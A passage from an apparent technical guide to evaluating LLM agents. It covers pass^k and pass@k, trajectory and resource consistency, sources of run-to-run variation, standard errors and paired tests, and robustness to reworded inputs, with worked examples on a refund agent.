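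Li and colleagues calculated their published pass^20 figures by raising c/n to the 20th power, the shortcut that overestimates. They chose it because the unbiased estimate gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes, and so hardly distinguishes between models on difficult tasks. When k equals n, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks solved in every run. For Kimi-K3 this is 68 out of 507, or 13.4%, well below the published 17.6%. For Claude Opus 5 it is 241 out of 507, which matches the published 47.5%. The gap between the two models is therefore about 34 percentage points, rather than the 30 implied by the published figures.

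An agent that succeeds in all 20 runs of a task may still have a true success rate below 100%. With a true rate of 95%, it would have a 36% chance of succeeding in all 20.

Some recorded failures may not be the agent's fault. The benchmark counts technical problems, such as an error from the company hosting the model, as failed runs. Rare errors barely affect average accuracy, but an otherwise perfect agent with such errors in 1% of runs would have a pass^20 of only 82%. The simulated user's wording also varies, and its messages sometimes include made-up information. Two language models flagged 6.3% of its follow-up messages as unsupported or contradictory, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked.

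Several measures together can show how a model has improved. Milletarì and Kundu, who also worked on ThinkingBox, compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on similar tasks. Average accuracy rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and pass^k also increased. But at k = 5 and k = 20, the difference in pass@k was too small to distinguish from chance. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

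The average also hid that the observed success rate fell on 126 tasks while rising on 291, though many of these changes were small enough to be noise.

### Trajectory consistency

All the measures so far use only the final grade, so they can miss large differences in what an agent does. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found this in medical tasks. They used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent reads patient records and files orders for tests, medicines and referrals. They ran 50 tasks five times each on two small models, with a lower and a higher setting for output randomness.

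With the larger model at the higher setting, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks that produced at least one order. In 28 of these tasks, the differences included the recorded value, the dose or the substance to be tested. Yet in 22 of the 43, all five runs failed the benchmark, which would count as perfect outcome consistency. The models had at most eight billion parameters, so these rates can't be generalized to stronger agents. But any benchmark that reports only pass or fail could hide the same kind of variation.

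Trajectory consistency measures how similar the actions themselves are across runs. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it in two ways, both by comparing every pair of runs of a task and averaging the results.

The distributional version measures how similar the agent's mix of actions is from run to run. It calculates the share of each type of action in each run and compares these shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no action types in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence.

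The sequence version measures whether the actions came in the same order. It uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer sequence gives a number between 0 and 1, and the score is again 1 minus the average of these numbers.

Suppose the refund agent normally finds the customer, finds the booking, checks the policy and pays the refund. The table compares this run with two others.

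| Change from the normal run | Same mix of actions | Same order of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the booking before the customer | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Skips the policy check | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The order score is lower for the harmless swap than for the skipped check because swapping two steps takes two edits and removing a step takes one. If the agent took all the usual steps but paid the wrong card, it would score 1.00 on both measures, since neither includes the details of an action. An evaluator can use these scores to choose which runs to inspect, but someone still has to judge whether the difference matters.

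The choice of runs to compare also affects the result. The paper's formulas use all runs, while Princeton HAL compares only successful ones, on the grounds that failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons. Comparing only successful runs would miss the variation in the failed medical runs.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were much more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) went into more detail by examining the arguments of each tool call, such as the recipient of an email or the date of a meeting. The study ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so they added no variation.

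Tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87, using the same edit distance as above, but argument consistency averaged only 0.69. Yagubyan measured argument consistency by lining up the calls in two runs step by step and dividing the number of arguments they shared by the number of distinct arguments in either. A step where the runs called different tools scores zero, so part of the gap comes from different tools rather than different arguments. Argument consistency fell to 0.52 for vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?"

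The high score for sequences doesn't necessarily contradict the Princeton result. Even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so their order couldn't vary much. The short tasks also help explain why 60% of first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests monitoring those two steps in deployed agents, but this may catch much less in tasks with dozens of steps.

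Runs with similar tool sequences were correct more often, at 90.2% when sequence similarity was at least 0.90 and 61.2% when it was lower. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness. If the pattern for tool sequences holds more widely, a company could use variation in them as a warning sign without knowing the right answer to each task.

There are two reasons for caution. The grading rules required the agent to call particular tools, so a run that left one out failed automatically as well as lowering the similarity score. Also, differences in arguments are harmless only in some tasks. Searching for "Alice" or "alice" returns the same contact, but two different doses of a medicine are not interchangeable.

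Bellibatlu and colleagues also show how to report such differences so that other researchers can compare them. The share of tasks on which any two runs differ can only go up as an evaluator adds runs, so the same agent can look worse over ten runs than over five. The share of pairs of runs that differ doesn't tend to rise as runs are added. For the larger medical model at the higher setting, the orders differed at least once in 100% of the tasks that produced any orders, but in 78% of pairs of runs.

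### Resource consistency

An agent can reach the same result by similar steps and still use very different amounts of time and money. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They calculate it for each resource, take the average, and convert it to a score:

resource consistency = exp(−average coefficient of variation)

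The score is 1 when use is identical in every run, 0.61 when the standard deviation is half the mean, and 0.37 when the two are equal. Princeton HAL includes cost, time, model calls, number of actions, errors and delay per call, and counts both failed and successful runs.

Dividing by the mean makes the score independent of price, so an expensive agent can score as well as a cheap one. The score therefore doesn't show whether the variation is affordable. If the cost of processing a refund varies between one and three cents, it is inconsistent but harmless, while the same relative variation in a task that costs $50 could push spending over budget.

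Rabanser and colleagues found that the amount of text and computing agents used varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA's open-ended questions. For most models, this variation grew as the questions became harder. The paper's overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcome, trajectory and resource consistency. Steady resource use can therefore offset inconsistent results in the score, so an evaluator who cares mainly about results should look at outcome consistency separately.

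### When variety is useful

One objection to these measures is that they could make an agent look unreliable when its runs differ in ways the user wants. Someone who asks for advertising slogans five times would be disappointed to get the same list each time, and a researcher may want an agent to try several approaches to a problem.

Rabanser and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that trajectory consistency may be undesirable in open-ended creative work and that users can leave it out of the overall score. Trajectory consistency is much more valuable when an auditor has to check how an agent reached its decisions.

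Outputs can also vary in content without varying in quality. A brainstorming tool could produce new slogans every time and still have high outcome consistency if each list is graded on whether it contains a usable one. Similarly, Yagubyan found that the agents' final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even though their tool sequences were mostly alike. A customer who gets the right refund is unlikely to mind that someone else's confirmation is worded differently.

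How much consistency an agent needs depends on how its output is used. If a person reviews each suggestion before using it, a bad one wastes little more than the time it takes to reject it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this is why programmers widely use AI coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could be a good assistant and still be unfit to work without supervision.

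The same distinction can guide the choice of measure. pass@k suits brainstorming, or programming with good tests, because a person or a test can pick the best of several attempts. pass^k suits an agent that acts without review. Retrying only helps, though, if the earlier failures did no damage. If the refund agent pays a stranger on its first attempt and the customer on its second, the task counts as solved under pass@2, but the airline has paid twice.

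## Finding the sources of variation and choosing the number of runs

Two runs of the same task can differ because of the model's random choices, the arithmetic on the server, the tools and simulated users around the agent, the grader, or an unannounced change of model. To measure how much one of these contributes, an evaluator lets it vary and holds the others fixed. Grading one saved run ten times, for example, shows the variation due to the grader alone.

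### Random sampling and temperature

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token.

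Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to make agent runs repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. They ran each combination ten times at the temperature recommended by the model's developers and ten times at temperature 0. Scores varied at least as much between runs at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperature.

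The temperature setting also changed the scores themselves. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained to fix software, solved 31.4% of tasks in one scaffold at its recommended temperature of 1.0, but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2, a larger model, did about equally well at both of its settings. To find out what users will get, an evaluator should therefore test at the temperature users will use and measure the variation with repeated runs.

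### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

Runs still differ at temperature 0 because computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In a language model the discrepancies are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen.

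The server splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size, meaning the number of requests it processes together, and this changes the order of additions. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Another common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab rejects this for the calculations that models perform when answering. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

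To measure the effect, the lab sent one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with server routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

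The fix makes the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one of the routines. The lab had put little effort into optimising the deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, added the same approach. An evaluator who needs exact repeats should also keep the hardware the same, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of GPUs can change a model's answers.

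Small differences matter more for agents because each action affects what the agent sees next. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 in which an agent had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The reasoning in both runs was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. In one run, the agent searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Such differences have more chances to grow in longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found that results varied most on tasks involving several applications.

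Deterministic arithmetic helps a developer reproduce a failure. A company that rents a model from a hosting service usually cannot make the model's arithmetic deterministic, so its evaluation should include the variation its customers will see.

### Tools, websites and simulated users

Besides resetting the database before each run, evaluators can save copies of web pages and make tools return stored results so that the agent's environment stays the same. This helps when comparing two agents, because neither gets an easier version of the task. To measure the effect of a live website, an evaluator can run the same agent on both the saved copy and the live site, then compare how much the results vary.

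However, a completely fixed environment can make a task too easy. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that a program could record the clicks from one successful run and replay them without looking at the screen. The replay would fail on a real website as soon as a button moved, but on a static benchmark its expected success rate equals the agent's pass@k.

Evaluators also need a rule for counting crashes and outages. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and excludes runs that failed because of the infrastructure, identified by signs such as exhausted credit, a dead test environment or no tool calls. ThinkingBox counts technical problems as failures. Excluding them gives a fairer comparison between models, but customers experience an outage as a failure whoever caused it, so an evaluator could report results with and without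 these runs. Excluding runs with no tool calls could also hide an agent's own failures, because an agent that gives up without trying any tools looks much like one whose tools never loaded.

Simulated users are harder to hold fixed because their replies depend on what the agent asks. Li and colleagues used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, as the user in every ThinkingBox run. Their simulated user is cooperative, keeps to one goal and sends at most ten follow-up messages. This setup supports fair comparisons, but it leaves out customers who misremember their booking number or change their minds. An evaluator can repeat some tasks with a different model as the user to see how much the results depend on the simulator.

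### The grader

Even an automatic grader can give different grades to the same work. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, submitted model-written programs to LeetCode, a website of programming problems with an automatic judge. About 8% of runs failed because the program exceeded a time or memory limit, and these verdicts can change when the same code is resubmitted.

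When a language model grades the runs, its grades can also vary. Like hosting errors, occasional grading mistakes add up in pass^k. If the judge wrongly failed 5% of correct runs at random, a perfect agent's pass^5 would be 77%. Grading a sample of saved runs several times shows whether the judge's grades vary. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, scores three runs of each task and combines variation in the answers and in the judge into one figure, so the two can't be separated.

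Li and colleagues kept most of this noise out of ThinkingBox by using a model as judge in only 30 of the 507 tasks. In the other 477, however, an agent can make the right change to the database, misreport it to the customer and still pass. Keeping the grader the same across runs hides no variation that users would experience, since they never deal with the grader. But a fixed judge can still make the same mistake every time, and only a comparison with human grades or another judge would reveal that.

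### Unannounced updates and training seeds

A hosting company can replace a model during an evaluation, as Together AI did while Princeton's team was testing DeepSeek R1. An evaluator can prevent this by running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, or by requesting a dated version if the provider offers one. Otherwise, the evaluator can record the time of each run and repeat a small set of tasks at intervals to help detect a change. Zhou and colleagues could not check for gradual changes because they submitted their runs in large batches and did not know in what order the providers processed them.

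When comparing two agents, it helps to alternate their runs so that any change in a shared service affects both. If the product always uses the latest version, testing a frozen one is misleading, and the company has to repeat the evaluation after each update.

Random training seeds cause an older form of the same problem. The seed is a number that determines a model's random starting settings and the random order of its training data, so the same training method can produce models with different scores when the seed changes. Bjarnason and colleagues cite papers from 2018 and 2021 on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. According to those papers, researchers had trouble reproducing published results and used only a few runs because the benchmarks required so much computation. Running a finished model repeatedly doesn't measure this variation. To show that one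 training method is better than another, researchers have to train several models with each.

### The variance of a mean score

Suppose a benchmark has M tasks and an evaluator runs each one N times. The per-task success rate p differs from task to task. Let t be the variance of p between tasks, and let w be the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run within a task. The variance of the mean score follows in three steps, as Milletarì and Kundu show:

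1. For one task, the observed success rate over N independent runs varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/N.
2. If the task is itself a random choice from a larger population, p also varies, with variance t. Adding the two parts gives t + w/N.
3. Averaging over M independently chosen tasks divides the variance by M.

variance of the mean score = (t + w/N)/M

The standard error is the square root of this variance. For example, t = 0.12, w = 0.08 and M = 100 would fit an agent with an average accuracy of about 72%. With one run per task, the variance is 0.20/100, so the standard error is 4.5 percentage points. With five runs per task, it is 3.7 points. More runs cannot reduce it below about 3.5 points, because repeating the same 100 tasks provides no information about other tasks.

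Using the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks would reduce the standard error to 2.0 points. Repeating tasks shows how consistent an agent is, but it cannot replace adding more tasks.

New tasks can cost much more than extra runs, though, since someone has to write and check them. If a new task costs c times as much as a run, the most precise score for a given budget comes from

N = √(c × w/t)

runs per task, according to Zhou and colleagues. In the example, a task that costs as much as 40 runs would justify about five runs of each. If new tasks were free, one run of each would be best.

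Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with two or three runs per task to estimate t and w separately. The estimate of w is the average over tasks of p̂(1 − p̂) × N/(N − 1), where p̂ is a task's observed success rate over N runs. The estimate of t is the variance of p̂ between tasks minus w/N, the part of that variance expected from chance.

They measured both quantities for 16 models on 99 LeetCode problems, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would therefore have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. These results are for single programs written at temperature 0.3, so extra runs could help more with agents or at higher temperatures.

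### Claims about this benchmark and claims about future tasks

The term t belongs in the formula only if the evaluator wants to predict performance on other tasks. For a claim about the 100 tasks in the benchmark, their difficulty is fixed and the only uncertainty comes from the runs, so the variance is w/(N × M). The standard errors in the example are then much smaller:

| Runs per task | Standard error for future tasks | Standard error for this benchmark |
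|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 3.5 points | 0.6 points |

A common mistake is to treat five runs on each of 100 tasks as 500 independent results. Zhou and colleagues found that this made confidence intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. Milletarì and Kundu show the underestimate for new problems in a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, where treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

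Results on different tasks can also be related. If ten programming tasks come from the same software repository, an agent that understands the repository's structure may solve most of them, so they provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated eight equally good systems on 40 repositories with ten tasks each. An analysis that treated all the tasks as independent found a false difference between at least two systems in 19% of simulations.

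The usual remedy is to resample whole repositories with a method called the bootstrap. The evaluator draws repositories at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on 370 tasks from only 46 repositories. The first confidence interval was too narrow because the author had resampled individual tasks instead of repositories.

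None of these calculations can correct for unrepresentative tasks. An airline could measure its refund agent precisely on simple requests and learn little about how the agent handles a cancelled connection with a partner airline.

The scaffold is another source of variation if the claim is about a model in general. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks. It measured reliability as the squared correlation between the observed scores and the scores that would result from averaging over all similar conditions. Reliability was at least 0.94 on every benchmark for particular combinations of model and scaffold, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for models across different scaffolds.

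Even an unlimited number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because most benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability for varied kinds of work from 0.44 to 0.75. The small number of scaffolds is mainly a problem for companies that plan to put a model into their own scaffold, rather than for those choosing a complete agent.

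### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can subtract one agent's success rate from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error of the average difference. This paired comparison is usually more precise than comparing two separate averages because tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other, and that shared difficulty cancels out.

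Suppose both agents have the values of t and w from the example, and their per-task success rates have a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the standard error of the difference between their scores on future tasks.

| Runs per task | Different tasks for each agent | Same tasks for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 5.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Unlimited | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |

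Extra runs help much more in the paired comparison, because pairing cancels much of the variance between tasks. Most of the remaining variance comes from chance within tasks, which extra runs reduce.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses two paired tests for repeated runs. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task. The McNemar test compares the tasks the agent solved in every run before a change with those it solved in every run afterward, and uses only the tasks that appear in one group but not the other.

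The McNemar test also works for single runs. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* reports that two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified scored 70.6% and 72.8%. The verdict changed on 53 of the 500 tasks, so 32 must have changed from failure to success and 21 from success to failure. The test would correctly find no clear difference between the two runs, because a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

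Published rankings often rest on differences too small to establish. Zhou and colleagues used paired comparisons on their 16 models and could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, resampled the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, corrected for the number of comparisons, and found the top two agents statistically tied. This correction matters because 16 models, for example, form 120 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would find about six false differences.

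### When the normal approximation fails

The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. By the central limit theorem (CLT), this is a good approximation for an average over many independent tasks, but it becomes poor when there are few tasks or the score is close to 0% or 100%. *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals with fewer than a few hundred datapoints* (Bowyer and colleagues, 2025) advises against using this approximation for smaller evaluations.

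If an agent solves 48 of 50 tasks, for example, the usual interval runs from 91% to an impossible 101%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 87% to 99%. If the agent solves all 50, the estimated standard error is zero, so the usual interval has no width, as if the agent could never fail. This problem matters most for requirements about rare failures, which need a different kind of bound.

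Another option is to use Bayesian methods, which start with a probability distribution for the unknown success rate, called the prior, and update it with the results. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues use this approach to replace pass@k and average accuracy with an estimate of the underlying success rate and a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability. With a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, five successes in five runs give an estimate of 86% and a 95% credible interval from 54% to almost 100%.

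*Don't Pass@𝑘* reports that, on four sets of competition maths problems, its method gave more stable rankings than pass@k with far fewer runs. The estimate depends on the prior, especially when there are few runs. An evaluator who expected the agent to succeed about 90% of the time would get a higher estimate from the same five successes, so it is worth reporting the prior and trying others.

### Noise in SWE-bench Verified

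Bjarnason and colleagues measured these effects on a widely used agent benchmark. They ran all 500 tasks ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Across the combinations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

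The gap between the best and worst runs overstates the typical difference between two runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so an apparent improvement of two or three points in a single run could still easily be noise.

These figures also give a rough estimate of w, because the variance of a single score on a fixed benchmark is w/M. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one scaffold with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so w was about 0.11, half of its total variance, A(1 − A). Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so w was about a quarter of its total variance. Repeating runs therefore improves the estimate for DeepSWE-preview much more than for Devstral-2.

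To decide how many runs a comparison needs, an evaluator chooses the smallest difference d worth detecting. If σ is the standard deviation between scores, the number of runs of the whole benchmark for each agent is

N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/d)²

This gives a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting a real one of size d. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a five-point difference takes two runs per agent, a two-point difference takes nine, and a one-point difference takes 36.

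These numbers apply only to claims about the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Half of DeepSWE-preview's variance lies between tasks, so the standard error of its score on future tasks would stay at about 1.5 points no matter how many times anyone repeated the benchmark. The three models also scored well below Qwen3.7 Max, and an agent with a different success rate needs its own estimate of σ.

### Whether pass^k rankings survive their error bars

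Estimates of pass^k are noisier than estimates of average accuracy. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimate for one task with success rate p and n runs:

Σ C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) × (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ), for r from 1 to k

Here r is the number of runs shared by two randomly chosen groups of k runs. With a success rate of 0.8 and five runs, the standard error of pass^3 is 0.36, twice that of the observed success rate. For a claim about future tasks, the uncertainty also includes the variance of pᵏ between tasks.

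Several researchers have begun to study this uncertainty, for example in the anonymous 2026 manuscript *Are agent reliability rankings real?* The ThinkingBox results from the previous section allow a rough check. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved 231, a difference of 2.0 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of this difference would be 3.1 points, so these totals do not establish which model is better. A paired test could be more precise, but it would require the results for each task.

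GPT-5.4 solved only 128 tasks in every one of the 20 runs, about 20 points behind GPT-6 Astra, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.9 points. Yet GPT-5.4's average accuracy was seven points higher, with a standard error of at most three points. These differences are large enough that the change in order between the two measures is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the tasks come from only five invented companies, so these standard errors could be too small for a claim about other businesses.

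One way to report such results is to give each agent a range of ranks. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* sets an agent's best possible rank at one more than the number of agents that are clearly better, and its worst at the total number of agents minus the number that are clearly worse. Among these three models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra would each have a range of first to second, and GPT-5.4 would rank third.

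## Testing robustness to ordinary changes in input and environment

A robustness test changes something that should not affect whether a system succeeds, such as the wording of a refund request or the order of fields in a database, and measures whether performance changes. The test needs repeated runs because results vary even when the task stays the same.

### The procedure

The test has five steps:

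1. List the changes that the system is likely to meet in use.
2. Generate variants of each task that contain these changes.
3. Check that each variant still has the same correct result, or work out the new one.
4. Run the original tasks and the variants several times each, keeping the model, scaffold and grader the same.
5. Compare the results on average and task by task.

Records of real use are the best source for the list of changes to test. An evaluator could use the airline's chat logs to learn how customers phrase refund requests, how often they misspell city names and how many give the booking number last. The evaluator can then weight the results by how often each change occurs. Without weighting, a test with twenty kinds of typing error and one kind of database change will mostly measure the effect of typing errors.

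Applying one change at a time helps to identify the cause of a failure. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM software tool that applies single changes from a catalogue of 68, including doubled spaces, different date formats and reordered data fields. The same input and settings always produce the same variant, except when a change needs a language model to write it. Two studies that use the tool to test "typos" will therefore introduce the same typos, while studies that write their own code might not.

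An evaluator can also combine changes by feeding the output of one into the next, but the order matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", while joining them first gives "Helloworld".

### Images, shifted data and text

ImageNet-C, a collection of damaged images that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, is an early test of robustness to ordinary changes in input. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when software adds fog or blur, so the original label remains correct and the evaluator can compare a model's predictions on the two versions.

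Shifted data differ from the training data because they come from another place, time or group of people. They are harder to interpret because there are no matching pairs. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of *WILDS*, a set of benchmarks with such shifts, including some in medical images. If a system reads scans less accurately at a new hospital, the cause might be a different scanner or patients whose conditions are harder to diagnose. Asking doctors to read a sample of scans from the new hospital and the original one would help separate these explanations.

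Work on language models began with similar tests of wording and layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that formatting alone could cause large differences in accuracy. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned primary-school maths problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Changing the numbers, unlike changing the names, usually changes the answer, so each template needs a formula to calculate it. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

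### Checking the variants

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a variant if it keeps the expected answer and all the information needed to reach it. They used a language model to check 100 examples of each change on each benchmark. For the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also checked 35 examples each time. The variant kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases judged.

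Tran applied a stricter test, using a language model to judge whether the original and the variant meant the same thing. The judge accepted every change of formatting but only 74% of changes to individual words. It also often rejected variants that put a persona or an emotional appeal before the question, even though such additions may leave the correct answer unchanged. But it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". Evaluators therefore need to read a sample of the variants, including some that the judge accepted.

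Variants of agent tasks can lose necessary information in less obvious ways. If an evaluator changes the date of a flight from "2026-05-12" to "05/12/2026", the agent can't tell whether it means 12 May or 5 December. Renaming a database field from "refundable" to "can_refund" is a fair test, but renaming it to "flag_7" with no explanation hides what the field means. Like wrong answer keys, variants with no correct solution make an agent look worse than it is.

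### Lost and gained tasks

Suppose the refund agent solves 80 of 100 tasks in their original wording and 78 after a rewording. The accuracy ratio, which is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, is 78/80, or 0.975. This looks like a very small effect, but the results for individual tasks could be as follows:

| | Solved after rewording | Failed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 68 | 12 |
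| Failed before | 10 | 10 |

The agent newly failed 12 tasks and newly passed 10, so the result changed on 22% of tasks. The 10 new passes would not help the customers whose tasks were among the 12 new failures.

Tran reports a real case of this, in which several models answered multiple-choice science questions after the tool had swapped easily confused words. Each model's net change in accuracy was close to zero, but about fifty of its answers changed. Tran's method compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, without random sampling, so most of these changes probably came from the wording.

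Gains and losses can cancel out in an average. One way to detect this is to report a second average that counts both as changes. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) reported both averages and found a large difference between them, which indicates that the models it tested both gained and lost on the altered questions.

### Repeating the baseline

The 22 changed results do not yet show that the agent is sensitive to wording. If it has an 80% chance of success on every task, two runs with identical wording will disagree on a given task with probability

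2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

On average, 32 of the 100 results would change even without rewording. Before attributing changes to the rewording, the evaluator has to rerun the original tasks and count how many results change.

The new wording needs repeated runs too. Let p be the success rate on a task in its original wording and q the rate after rewording. Two original runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two reworded runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). An original run and a reworded run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If the evaluator subtracts the average disagreement within the two wordings from the disagreement between them, the remainder is

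(p − q)²

This measure is zero when rewording a task leaves its success rate unchanged and positive when the rate rises or falls, so gains and losses on different tasks cannot cancel out.

For example, suppose a rewording raises the success rate from 80% to 100% on half of the tasks and lowers it to 60% on the other half. Average accuracy stays at 80%. An original run and a reworded run disagree on 32% of tasks, as often as two original runs do, so repeating only the original wording would suggest that the rewording has no effect. But two reworded runs disagree on only 24% of tasks. Disagreement between runs with the same wording therefore averages 28%, and disagreement across wordings is 4 percentage points higher. This difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 change in each task's success rate.

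### Comparing the measures

Suppose the evaluator tries four more rewordings of the same 100 tasks, and the agent solves 81, 79, 80 and 74 tasks. Its average over all five rewordings is 78.4%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ratio | Average accuracy on the variants ÷ baseline accuracy | 0.98 |
| Mean drop | Baseline accuracy − average accuracy on the variants | 1.6 points |
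| Worst variant | Baseline accuracy − lowest accuracy on any variant | 6 points |
| Share of tasks changed | Tasks whose result differs from the baseline, for the first rewording | 22% |

The accuracy ratio can be used to compare agents with different baselines, but it does not show the absolute loss in accuracy. A ratio of 0.9 could mean a fall from 80% to 72% or from 10% to 9%. The ratio is also unstable when the baseline is low, because a few lucky runs can change it greatly.

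Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better after a change. The cap biases scores slightly downward, because chance can lower a score but not raise it above 1. If chance alone gives the uncapped ratio a standard deviation of 0.05, an agent unaffected by the changes will score about 0.98 on average.

The mean drop is easy to interpret because a drop of 1.6 points means 16 more failures per 1,000 requests. Like the ratio, it lets gains on some tasks cancel losses on others.

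The worst variant's score is useful if many customers could end up using the same bad wording, for instance if the airline puts it on a button in its app. However, picking the lowest of several noisy scores exaggerates the effect. If the agent's true success rate is 80% on every task and wording, each score on 100 tasks has a standard error of four points. The lowest of five such scores will be about 4.7 points below 80 on average, so the six-point drop in the example is weak evidence of a bad wording. The evaluator can run that wording again to see whether the low score persists.

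Taking the worst result separately for each task, as HELM does, is even more sensitive to chance. An agent with an 80% success rate on every task would succeed on all five variants of a task only 33% of the time, even if the wording made no difference. That 33% would be its worst-case accuracy, the same as its pass^5 with a single wording.

The share of tasks whose outcome changes captures gains and losses that cancel out in the average, but it can be high simply because the agent is inconsistent. Subtracting the share that differs between identical runs gives a more informative measure.

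### Sensitivity to wording in newer models

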